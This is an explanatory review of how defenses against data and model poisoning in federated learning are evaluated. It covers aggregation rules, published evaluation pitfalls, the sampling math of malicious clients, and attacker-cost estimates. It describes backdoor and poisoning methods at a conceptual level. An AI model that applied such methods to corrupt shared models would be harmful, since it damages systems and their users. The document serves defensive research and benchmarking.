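# How defenses against poisoning in federated learning are evaluated and benchmarked

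## Federated training, poisoning attacks and the defenses under test

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates and sends the improved model back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with smartphones in mind. Google has used the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for recognizing the phrase "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

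The server in federated learning has no access to the training data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. Anyone who controls a few clients can therefore send updates that damage the model or plant a hidden behavior in it, which is called poisoning. Researchers have proposed many defenses, most of which replace the step in which the server combines updates. They test these defenses mainly in simulation, by splitting a public dataset among simulated clients, making some of the clients malicious, training with and without the defense, and comparing the resulting models. The published results often contradict one another, and much of the disagreement comes from details of the training, the attack and the defense.

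### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues break into five steps. The server selects some clients, which download the current model. Each client computes an update on its own data. The server then aggregates the updates, or combines them into one, and applies the result to the shared model.

McMahan and colleagues gave two versions of the client's part. Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of examples on client $k$, $n$ for the total over the participating clients, and $F_k$ for the model's average error (its loss) on client $k$'s data. In FedSGD a client computes one gradient, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and the server steps the other way:

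$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In FedAvg the client does more work before it reports. It starts from $w_t$, cuts its data into batches of $B$ examples, takes a gradient step on each batch, and goes through the whole dataset $E$ times. That leaves it with a model of its own, $w^k_{t+1}$, and the server averages these models:

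$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg in which each client makes one pass with all its data in a single batch. A client with 600 examples takes one step per round under FedSGD, and 60 under FedAvg with batches of 50 and five passes. Later papers use the name FedSGD more loosely. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes it as one gradient on a sampled subset of the client's data.

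Both versions fit a template in which client $k$ sends an update $\Delta_k$ (under FedAvg, $w^k_{t+1} - w_t$) and the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_s \, A(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m)$$

where $\eta_s$ is the server's own learning rate and $A$ is the aggregation rule. With the weighted mean for $A$ and $\eta_s = 1$, this is FedAvg again. Most defenses swap in a different $A$. Even the weights $n_k/n$ become a liability once some clients are malicious, because the server has only the client's word for $n_k$. *FLAME* (2021), which proposes a defense against hidden behaviors, gives every client equal weight for that reason.

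Federations also differ in scale. In a cross-silo federation, typically 2 to 100 organizations train together, nearly all of them are always available, and the server can identify each one. A cross-device federation draws on a million to ten billion phones or similar devices, of which 50 to 5,000 train in a given round. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of those to drop out midway and a typical device to take part only once during training. A defense that compares a client's update with its earlier ones would therefore have few, if any, earlier updates to use in a cross-device federation.

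### What an attacker can aim for and touch

An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. Many papers call such attacks Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may send anything. A targeted attack changes the model's answers only on chosen inputs. The usual form is the backdoor. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that the model learns to label any green car with the mark as a bird. Some backdoors need no mark, as when the attacker teaches the model to label all green cars as birds. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while Khan and colleagues keep "backdoor" for attacks with an embedded trigger.

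Khan and colleagues call targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only some inputs. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, call them harder to detect, because an untargeted attack reveals itself by lowering overall accuracy, while the server's operator usually doesn't know which backdoor to look for. I see no real conflict between these judgments, since the first is about damage and the second is about detection. But a defense can do well against one kind of attack and badly against the other, so a paper that tests only one kind doesn't show how well the defense handles the other.

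In data poisoning, the attacker alters training examples on the malicious clients, for instance by flipping labels, and lets normal training run. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update itself. Every poisoned dataset yields some update, so a model-poisoning attacker can do at least as much as a data-poisoning one. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a hybrid class, in which the attacker poisons the data and also tampers with the training or enlarges the resulting update. In its catalogue of attacks, nearly all the pure model-poisoning attacks assume FedSGD, while the hybrid backdoors assume a different family of training algorithms.

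### Ten clients and one parameter

In a model with a single parameter, nine honest clients might send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, while a tenth, malicious client sends −100.

| Aggregation rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | −9.1 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and the lowest value) | 0.975 |

The mean now points in the wrong direction and is nine times too large. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines updates with any fixed weighted sum, one malicious client that has access to the other updates can set the result to any value. In this example, the client would send −19 to make the mean exactly −1.0.

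The trimmed mean comes out slightly low because it dropped an honest client's 1.2 along with the −100. An attacker who sends 0.8 gets the same 0.975 with an update that looks like everyone else's. Trimming therefore limits the damage but doesn't remove it, and the subtler untargeted attacks exploit this by repeating small shifts over millions of parameters and hundreds of rounds. The server also has to trim enough values. If two of the ten clients send −100, the other eight send 1.0, and the server still drops only one value at each end, the trimmed mean falls to about −11.6, while the median stays at 1.0.

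### The defenses that recur

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed the **median** and the **trimmed mean**, which the server applies to each parameter separately, using only the current round's updates. The median keeps the middle value. The trimmed mean drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. $\beta$ must be at least the fraction of clients the attacker controls, $\alpha$, so whoever sets it has to guess $\alpha$. Both rules need an honest majority, and the proofs assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, with $N$ clients holding $s$ examples each, the trimmed mean's error for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point) is of order $\alpha/\sqrt{s} + 1/\sqrt{sN}$, the lowest order any method can achieve. For a fixed $\alpha$, adding clients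 does not shrink the first term; only more data on each client does.

**Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. With $n$ clients of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors, keeps the one with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the ten-client example, an honest update of 1.0 scores 0.08 and the malicious update of −100 scores more than 71,000. Krum requires a value for $f$ that satisfies $2f+2<n$, and it assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution.

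**Multi-Krum** averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. Practitioners had long preferred it when *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust. The paper also gives a lower bound for every aggregation rule. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is, in the worst case, at least $f/(n-2f)$ times the variance of the honest updates. With two malicious clients in ten that factor is 1/3, and with four it is 2. Under any rule, an attacker has more room when the honest clients differ more from one another.

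Two papers that report a comparison with Multi-Krum may have used different rules under that name. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) describes Multi-Krum as removing the $f$ updates farthest from the mean update, and objects that an attacker can shift that mean. The definition in Bareilles and colleagues does not use that mean.

**Norm clipping** limits the length of each update, whatever its direction. The server divides each update $\Delta_k$ by $\max(1, \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)$, which shortens any update longer than the threshold $M$ to length $M$. This weakens attackers who scale up their update to outweigh the others. With $M=2$ in the example, the −100 becomes −2 and the mean recovers to 0.7. The server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers, but it does need a good $M$. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows $M$ and keeps its update just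 within that limit.

In **FLTrust** (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small, clean root dataset of about 100 examples and computes its own update $g_0$ from it each round. It gives each client's update $g_i$ the trust score $\max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$, where the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. The server then rescales every client update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them with the trust scores as weights, so an update that points away from $g_0$ gets zero weight. The method does not need an honest majority, and the paper reports tests with up to 60% malicious clients. It does need a root dataset that is free of poison and not too different from the clients' data.

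**FoolsGold**, the defense in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, targets an attacker who runs many fake clients, or sybils. The server adds up each client's past updates, compares the directions of these sums pair by pair, and reduces the weight of clients whose sums point in similar directions. It assumes that sybils resemble each other because they share a goal, while honest clients differ because their data is diverse. Krum makes the opposite assumption and treats similarity as a sign of honesty. FoolsGold sets no limit on the number of sybils, but it needs at least one honest client with data for each class, and it cannot catch an attacker who uses a single client. The paper recommends pairing it with another defense.

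*FLAME* defends against backdoors in three steps. First, the server clusters the clients' models by the angles between them, using the HDBSCAN algorithm with a minimum cluster size of just over half the clients, and discards every model outside the resulting cluster. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length of all updates that round. Finally, it adds random noise in proportion to that median to remove any remaining backdoor. The first two steps depend on more than half of the clients being honest.

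In **DeepSight**, the server feeds random inputs to the clients' models, looks for anomalies in their internal activations and outputs, and uses the results to separate malicious updates from benign ones. It needs access to each client's model but no clean dataset. *Venomancer* (2024) tests a new backdoor attack against DeepSight, running the defense with three random seeds, 20,000 random inputs per seed and a threshold of 1/3.

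**FLDetector** checks whether each client's updates are consistent over time. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the server predicts a client's next update from its previous one plus a correction for how the shared model has changed since. The server then computes a suspicion score from the distance between the predicted and actual updates over recent rounds. If the scores fall into separate groups, the server removes the clients in the group with the higher average and restarts training without them. The method assumes that only honest updates are predictable from their own history.

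**FedRecover** repairs a model after an attack. It needs a stored copy of every update and every global model from the original training, and it relies on a separate detector to identify the malicious clients. The server then replays the training without those clients. To reduce the work for honest clients, it estimates most of their updates from the stored history and requests exact ones only in the opening rounds, at regular intervals, when an estimate looks abnormal, and at the end. Khan and colleagues consider both FedRecover and FLDetector incompatible with cross-device federations, where a client does not take part in every round.

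Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, protects their privacy but rules out any defense that inspects updates one by one. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* explicitly assumes that the protocol is not in use. Norm clipping could in principle work with secure aggregation if clients prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough, though Sun and colleagues considered doing this efficiently an open problem.

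### What an experimenter must choose

Khan and colleagues divide an evaluation into six components: the dataset, its distribution among the clients, the training algorithm, the type of federation, the attack, and the method of measuring the outcome. Three experiments from the papers above show how much these choices can vary.

| Choice | *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* | Sun and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
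|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST (handwritten digits) | EMNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR10 (small color photographs) |
| Model | One layer | Five-layer convolutional network | ResNet20, a deeper image network |
| Clients | 10 honest, plus sybils | 3,383, with 30 per round | 100 |
| Split of the data | One digit per honest client | By writer | Unequal class mixes, generated artificially |
| Local training | Single gradient steps, batches of 50 | 5 passes, batches of 20 | 2 passes, batches of 16 |
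| Malicious clients | As many sybils as the attacker adds | 3.3% or 0.33% | 20% |
| Attack | Label flipping or backdoor | Backdoor: some writers' 7s become 1s | Untargeted model poisoning |
| Measure | Attack rate and accuracy | Accuracy on the main task and on the backdoor | Accuracy on test data |

No row has the same entry in all three columns, so a defense's good score in one column would be weak evidence of how well it works in the other two.

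An evaluation also involves choices that rarely fit into a table. The experimenter decides what the attacker knows. Cao and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees only the malicious clients' data and updates from one who also sees every honest update and the aggregation rule. Avent and colleagues add whether malicious clients can coordinate, how often they can take part, and whether they can change tactics during training. The experimenter also chooses the defense's settings, such as $\beta$, $f$, $M$ or the root dataset, and may give the defense either the true number of attackers or a guess. Other choices are the software, the number of repeated runs, and which version of the defense to run. For example, the main FoolsGold experiments each average five runs and switch off the history of past updates, a central part of the design that the paper tests separately.

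## What reviews of published evaluations found

The main evidence on how defense papers make these choices comes from Khan and colleagues, who recorded what each of 50 papers chose for the six components of an evaluation and identified six common mistakes, which they call pitfalls. This work extends the group's shorter 2023 paper, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues), which covered the same 50 papers but left out two components, the type of federation and the method of measuring the outcome. The newest of the 50 papers dates from 2023, and 21 date from 2020 or earlier, so the percentages published in 2025 don't reflect practice after 2023.

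### The 50 papers and how Khan and colleagues sort defenses

Khan and colleagues call the 50 papers "top-tier" but give no search terms, list of venues or rule for inclusion. They cite 19 of the 50 as preprints, though some of those later appeared at leading conferences. At least one of the 50, *Analyzing Federated Learning Through an Adversarial Lens* (2019), is better known for an attack than for a defense, and Zhang and colleagues list it as the source of a backdoor attack. The percentages therefore describe these 50 papers and are only a rough guide to the field. Even with a random sample of 50, a share of 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

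Khan and colleagues also classify defenses on three dimensions. The first is what the defense does to the updates:

- It can filter them, as Krum, the trimmed mean and FLDetector do.
- It can re-weight them, as FLTrust does. Other defenses set the weights from each local model's loss on a small dataset, or by solving an optimization problem.
- It can modify them, as norm clipping and FedRecover do. In Cronus, clients send their models' predictions in place of parameters. Ditto adds a term to each client's training objective to limit the harm a poisoned shared model can do to the client's own model.

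The second dimension is what information the server has. It may hold a small dataset, and it may receive full updates or only a condensed form, such as the predictions used in Cronus. The third is when the defense acts, which can be before aggregation, after aggregation, during local training or after training ends. In this scheme, neither the trimmed mean nor FedRecover needs a dataset on the server, but the trimmed mean filters updates before aggregation, while FedRecover modifies them after training. Most of the classified defenses run on the server before aggregation.

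The classification is meant to help practitioners choose and combine defenses. Khan and colleagues also used it to pick three dissimilar defenses for their experiments: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. None of the three needs a dataset on the server, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about methods that do, such as FLTrust. The experiments also cover only untargeted attacks, although 15 of the 50 papers test a backdoor and eight of those test only backdoors.

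### The six pitfalls

1. **Intrinsically robust datasets.** On a task as easy as MNIST, a model can stay accurate under attack even if the defense contributes little.
2. **Homogeneous client data.** If all clients draw their data from the same distribution (IID data), honest updates lie close together and a malicious one is easier to spot.
3. **Slow-converging algorithms.** FedSGD needs many more rounds than FedAvg, which gives the attacker more time to do damage.
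4. **Limited settings.** Tests on small federations ignore what it would cost an attacker to control thousands of devices, and what it would cost the server to run the defense at that scale.
5. **Naive attacks.** Random noise, flipped labels, and flipped signs or bits were known to be weak, so surviving them proves little.
6. **Unfair metrics.** A single accuracy figure for the shared model hides the clients and classes for which it works badly.

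Khan and colleagues recommend evaluating defenses on tasks of varying difficulty, including language tasks, with data that is either naturally divided among users or split unequally. They also recommend using fast training algorithms, running cross-device tests, and measuring accuracy per client and per class. Defenses should, in their view, be tested against both the strongest published attacks and adaptive attacks built for the specific defense.

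Their paper classifies all 50 papers in a table, so readers can check the percentages in the text. The right-hand column below comes from counting the rows of that table.

| Pitfall | Share given in the text | Count in the table of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust datasets | About 30% rely on MNIST | 35 use MNIST; 7 use only MNIST |
| Homogeneous data | About 50% use IID data | 22, plus 1 marked "both" |
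| Slow algorithms | About 40% use FedSGD | 20, plus 1 that uses both algorithms |
| Limited settings | 24% test the cross-device setting | 12 |
| Naive attacks | About 40% use only simple attacks | 14, or 20 on a looser definition |
| Unfair metrics | 4% report per-client results | 1 |

The figures for FedSGD and the cross-device setting match, and the one for IID data is close, but the MNIST figure does not match. According to the abstract, around 30% of the papers "solely use" MNIST, while the body describes MNIST as the predominant dataset, "constituting 30% of the works". Neither statement matches the table, in which 70% of the papers use MNIST and 14% use only MNIST.

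The 30% figure may come from a 2023 paper, in which Khan and colleagues wrote that most papers use MNIST and that 30% of "these works" base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone. This group included papers with several datasets, such as FedRecover, which has one figure covering four datasets and reports everything else on MNIST. Khan and colleagues name three such papers. Adding the seven that use only MNIST gives ten, or 29% of the 35 papers that use it at all. If this is the source of the 30%, the later paper's abstract changed "mostly relies on" to "solely uses" and also changed the group the percentage refers to. The better figures to cite from the survey are the 70% of papers that use MNIST and the 14% that use only MNIST.

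The 40% figure for simple attacks depends on which papers count as testing only simple attacks. Fourteen papers test nothing beyond noise, flipped labels or signs, and crude changes to the gradient. Six more combine attacks of this kind with a backdoor, and including them gives exactly 40%. Including them is debatable because a backdoor has a different goal, and stopping one shows an ability that withstanding random noise does not.

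Khan and colleagues make two smaller errors that don't affect their overall findings. They put the share of papers with per-client results at 4%, which would be two papers, but the table has only one, Ditto. They also describe an "exclusive reliance" on image datasets, but the table lists at least five papers that use text, such as tweets, Reddit posts and news articles.

Some entries in the table are inferences. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Khan and colleagues explain that they sometimes had to work out the training algorithm from a paper's pseudocode. They also name three papers that they could not classify in some respect, but the table has an entry for all three in every column. None of the six pitfalls covers a defense paper's failure to make clear which algorithm it used.

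### Older guidelines and other surveys

Several of the pitfalls have counterparts outside federated learning. Khan and colleagues compare their list with two earlier guides. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) covers security systems that use machine learning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) covers defenses against inputs designed to fool a trained model.

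Three of the pitfalls Arp and colleagues describe correspond to ones on the federated list. Using an inappropriate baseline resembles using FedSGD, evaluating only in the laboratory resembles neglecting large federations, and using inappropriate performance measures resembles relying on a single accuracy figure. Arp and colleagues object to overall accuracy because it reveals little about false positives and false negatives, whereas Khan and colleagues object because it hides differences among clients. The federated list overlaps with the guide by Carlini and colleagues on the choice of attacks and the demand for adaptive ones. Neither guide covers differences among clients' data, since these arise only when many parties train together.

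By 2019, researchers in a neighboring field had published advice to test defenses against an attacker who knows the defense. Of the 50 papers, 29 date from 2021 or later, and six of those still test only the simplest attacks.

Other surveys of poisoning mostly catalog attacks and defenses. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the FLPoison benchmark, compare seven surveys from 2022 to 2024 on eight criteria. By their account, two run no experiments on poisoning, four test only data poisoning, and one tests only model poisoning. None tests both, which matters because a server cannot know in advance which kind of attack it will face. They also report that none of the surveys compares results across training algorithms, offers common design guidelines or releases a shared benchmark.

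That comparison also has weaknesses. FLPoison meets all eight criteria, but its creators chose them. Zhang and colleagues list *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) in their table as testing only data poisoning, but describe it in their appendix as exclusively about model poisoning. They also do not mention the 2023 paper on pitfalls, which had already made recommendations for evaluating defenses, though not for designing them.

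Attack papers often use similar evaluation setups. Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, compared six of them. Two of the three on data poisoning used IID data, three of the six considered attackers who adapt to the defense, and most of the six tested image classification. Six papers are too few for useful percentages, but these findings are consistent with a remark by Khan and colleagues that the pitfalls they identified also apply to attacks. An attack tested only in a small federation may look more dangerous than it would be in a large one.

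*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how data affects federated training, notes that some of the works it surveys do not report how unequal their clients' data is, so it uses "non-IID" for anything from mildly to extremely unequal splits. A paper could therefore technically avoid the second pitfall with a split that is barely different from IID, and a table of experimental choices would not show this.

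*BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, reports inconsistent settings and unrealistic assumptions about attackers across studies. Its code review also found that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their reported performance, which checking the datasets and attacks listed in a paper would not reveal.

### From common habits to wrong conclusions

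Counting how many papers share a habit shows how common it is, but finding out whether it changed any conclusions requires repeating the test with only that choice altered. Khan and colleagues ran such experiments for each pitfall, but on three defenses, so the effects may not hold for the other papers in the survey.

The pitfalls also bias results in different directions. MNIST, IID data and naive attacks make a defense look better than it is. FedSGD tends to make it look worse, because training takes longer and gives the attacker more rounds. In 2023 Khan and colleagues criticized papers for using slow algorithms "to motivate the need for their new defenses", which exaggerates the threat. Small federations with many malicious clients exaggerate it too. When a paper uses both IID data and FedSGD, the two biases oppose each other, and counting pitfalls doesn't show which is larger.

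Of the 20 papers that use only FedSGD, 16 use IID data, compared with 6 of the 29 that use only FedAvg. Nine papers combine FedSGD, IID data and only simple attacks, and four of those nine use only the MNIST dataset. The weaknesses are therefore concentrated in one part of the literature, and an average over all 50 papers makes them look more evenly spread than they are.

This is probably partly because many of these papers belong to an older line of work on distributed computing, in which machines split one dataset and send single gradients. The 2023 table includes the papers that introduced Krum and analyzed the trimmed mean. Their proofs assume IID data, so it is reasonable to test the rules on such data, but it is a mistake to cite those tests as evidence that the rules will protect a federation of phones.

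The five attacks that Khan and colleagues cite as strong appeared between 2019 and 2021. Three of the 14 papers that tested only the simplest attacks appeared between 2016 and 2018, so their researchers can't be faulted for leaving out the stronger ones. Their results are no better as evidence today, though, because testing a defense only against random noise doesn't show whether it can withstand a competent attacker.

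The survey also leaves out some choices that may matter more than those it counts. It lists the attacks each paper used but not whether the attacker knew the defense, so it gives no figure for adaptive attacks, even though Khan and colleagues recommend them. For example, FedRecover's entry lists only the Fang attack, although Khan and colleagues acknowledge that FedRecover was also tested against an adaptive attack on MNIST. The table has no columns for the number of repeated runs, how the defense's parameters were set, or the fraction of malicious clients. Khan and colleagues set that fraction at 20% in their own experiments to match earlier papers, although they call it unreasonable for federations in practice.

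## The attacker's share of clients and how often they are selected

A malicious fraction of 20% is a share of all clients in the federation, but the aggregation rule works only on updates from the clients the server selects for each round. That group may contain no malicious clients or mostly malicious ones. The amount of poison that reaches the model therefore depends on the total number of clients $N$, the number $m$ that the attacker controls, the number $n$ that the server selects per round, and how the server selects them.

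### From a share of all clients to a share of one round

Suppose the server draws $n$ different clients at random each round. The number of malicious clients among them, $X$, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{N-m}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator counts the selections with exactly $k$ malicious clients, and the denominator counts all possible selections. The average is $nm/N$. In a cross-silo federation where every client takes part in every round, $X$ always equals $m$. In any other federation it varies, and with a small $n$ it varies a lot. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 10 selected per round, the formula gives:

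| Malicious clients among the 10 | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 31.8% |
| 3 | 20.9% |
| 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 or more | 2.5% |

On average, two of the ten clients selected each round are malicious, so an experimenter might set the trimmed mean to drop two values at each end. But about 32% of rounds include three or more malicious clients, and some of their values can then survive the trimming. Over 500 rounds, about 13 will include at least five malicious clients. In those rounds, rules that need an honest majority have no guarantee, whatever their settings.

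The malicious share of selected clients varies less from round to round when more clients are selected. With 1,000 clients, 200 of them malicious, and 100 selected per round, that share reaches 30% in under 1% of rounds.

Simulations can hide this problem by giving the defense the number of malicious clients in each round. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, describe the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum as rules that are given this number, and say it can be difficult to estimate. *BackFed* gives Multi-Krum the exact number in its detection tests. Multi-Krum caught 82% to 85% of malicious updates in these tests on CIFAR-10, the best overall result among six detectors.

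*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of 100 clients an attacker must control to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round of ten. The paper gives 71, which is correct if the server can draw the same client twice in one round; the hypergeometric formula gives 69. Either way, attack experiments that place four malicious clients in every round of ten imply an attacker who controls about 70% of the federation. With 20 malicious clients, four or more appear in only 11% of rounds.

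Chen and colleagues calculate that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a 0.001% chance of happening when the server selects 10% of clients each round. That is correct if the attacker controls one particular client ($0.1^5$), but an attacker with ten clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round. This happens 67% of the time, so the chance of having a client selected in all of five given consecutive rounds is about 13%.

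### How many clients a robust rule needs per round

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this variation affects robust aggregation. It first considers a server that selects one client per round. Selecting a malicious client even once gives the attacker full control, so training can succeed only if every selected client is honest. If $m$ of the $N$ clients are malicious, the probability of this over $T$ rounds is $(1-m/N)^T$. Even with 0.1% malicious clients, that is only 61% after 500 rounds.

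For larger samples, they derived a number of clients per round that keeps malicious clients below half of every round with probability at least $p$:

$$n_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(4T/(1-p)\right)}{D(1/2,\; m/N)} \right\rceil + 2$$

where $D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$ measures how far apart two proportions are. As $m/N$ approaches one half, $D$ approaches zero and the required sample grows without limit. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the formula gives:

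| Malicious share of all clients | Clients needed per round |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |

If a federation has fewer clients than the formula requires, the server has to select all of them. The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so training can succeed somewhat below it. Allouah and colleagues trained on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. Robust aggregation failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, compared with the formula's threshold of 57. They also proved that the threshold is right up to a constant factor, so if the server samples far fewer clients, at least one round will probably include too many malicious clients for the aggregation rule to handle.

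The rule must also be set to tolerate the worst round rather than the average one, and this has a cost. For 150 clients with 15 malicious, Allouah and colleagues selected 26 per round and set the rule to tolerate 11 malicious updates, although the average is 2.6. A trimmed mean with that setting drops 22 of the 26 values for each parameter and averages the remaining four. In their analysis, the error that remains after long training is of order

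$$\frac{b}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right)$$

where $b$ is the number of malicious updates the rule tolerates, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the clients' gradients, $K$ is the number of local training steps, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients differ. Here $b/n$ is 0.42, about four times the true malicious share. Larger samples bring $b/n$ closer to the true share, but with diminishing returns. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, selecting about 200 per round already gives an error of the best possible order.

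Another approach is to limit the damage in rounds where most of the selected clients are malicious. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) proposed a clipping method to do this. However, its analysis requires all clients to take part in some rounds, as Allouah and colleagues point out, and this is impossible for a federation of phones.

Defense papers that select ten clients per round with 20% malicious therefore test their rules well below this threshold. If a rule fails there, the sample size may be the cause, and any other rule that needs an honest majority has the same problem.

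### *Back to the Drawing Board*

Through 2021, papers on untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, all active in every round, with 20% to 50% of them malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021; published in 2022) argued that these figures bear little relation to deployed systems. Two of its four authors worked at Google, and it became a standard reference for realistic attacker budgets.

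Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attacker by objective, knowledge and capability. They fix the objective as untargeted damage and assume that the attacker can read the data of compromised clients only. That leaves three choices with two options each:

- The attacker uses either model poisoning or data poisoning.
- The attacker either can inspect the current global model ("whitebox") or cannot ("nobox").
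- The attacker either adapts the poison during training ("online") or prepares it once in advance ("offline").

The paper considers two of the eight combinations practical. In nobox offline data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data on some devices before training and has no access to the software. In whitebox online model poisoning, the attacker breaks into devices and rewrites their updates whenever the server selects them. The paper rules out the other six by argument. Anyone who can rewrite updates can also read the model, so nobox model poisoning is a contradiction. An attacker with whitebox access would choose the strongest option, online model poisoning. An attacker who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to during training. The paper's text and table swap the labels T4 and T5 for the two practical cases, so it is safer to cite them by description.

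One estimate of the realistic share of malicious clients is at most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The argument for these limits is based on cost. Google's Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Buying and modifying a device costs about \$25. The attacker must also evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code compatible with a changing app, and anyone able to do this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. At \$25 each, the 100,000 phones needed to control 0.01% of Gboard would cost \$2.5 million, which is expensive but affordable for a government. Both limits come from surveys and expert discussions, and nobody had measured them in real attacks.

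The experiments covered three datasets: FEMNIST with 34,000 clients, CIFAR10 with 1,000, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, with 5,000. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran existing attacks as well as stronger ones of their own, against the plain mean, norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. The introduction gives these accuracies for the plain mean:

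| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded from such results that even the undefended mean is highly robust in production, contrary to earlier claims that one malicious client can stop it from converging. The evidence for this is weak. For FEMNIST, the results section reports losses of about 2 points from model poisoning and 5 from data poisoning, but the introduction implies 10 and 2. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production service, and two of the model-poisoning losses in the table are larger than that. The CIFAR10 figure also can't describe an attacker who controls whole clients, because 0.01% of that federation's 1,000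 clients is a tenth of a client.

Their measure of damage, the highest accuracy in any round without an attack minus the highest in any round with one, matters even more. Against the plain mean, their attacker multiplies its update by as much as $10^{20}$, so a single selection ruins the model. On FEMNIST, 0.01% is three or four clients, and with 50 selected in each of 500 rounds, the server would pick at least one of them in roughly 90% of runs. A run that reached 80% accuracy in round 200 and collapsed in round 201 would still count as only a two- or three-point loss. An operator who noticed the collapse could restore the earlier model, but the attack would still have ruined training under the plain mean.

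Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, at realistic fractions of malicious clients, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any dataset when the server used a robust rule (norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean). In most settings this was still true with 1% malicious clients. They also trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients to check for damage that builds up slowly. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean showed none, and norm clipping lost less than 5 points. With 10% malicious clients on FEMNIST, attacks did more harm to the trimmed mean than to norm clipping, which needs much less computation. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was enough to stop data poisoning.

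They also considered cross-silo federations, where data poisoning by a small share of the organizations' customers had no effect, even with the plain mean. They did not test model poisoning there because they thought attackers were unlikely to break into such organizations and stay inside long enough. Overall, they concluded that defenses that need little computation are enough in production and that researchers should question the need for elaborate ones.

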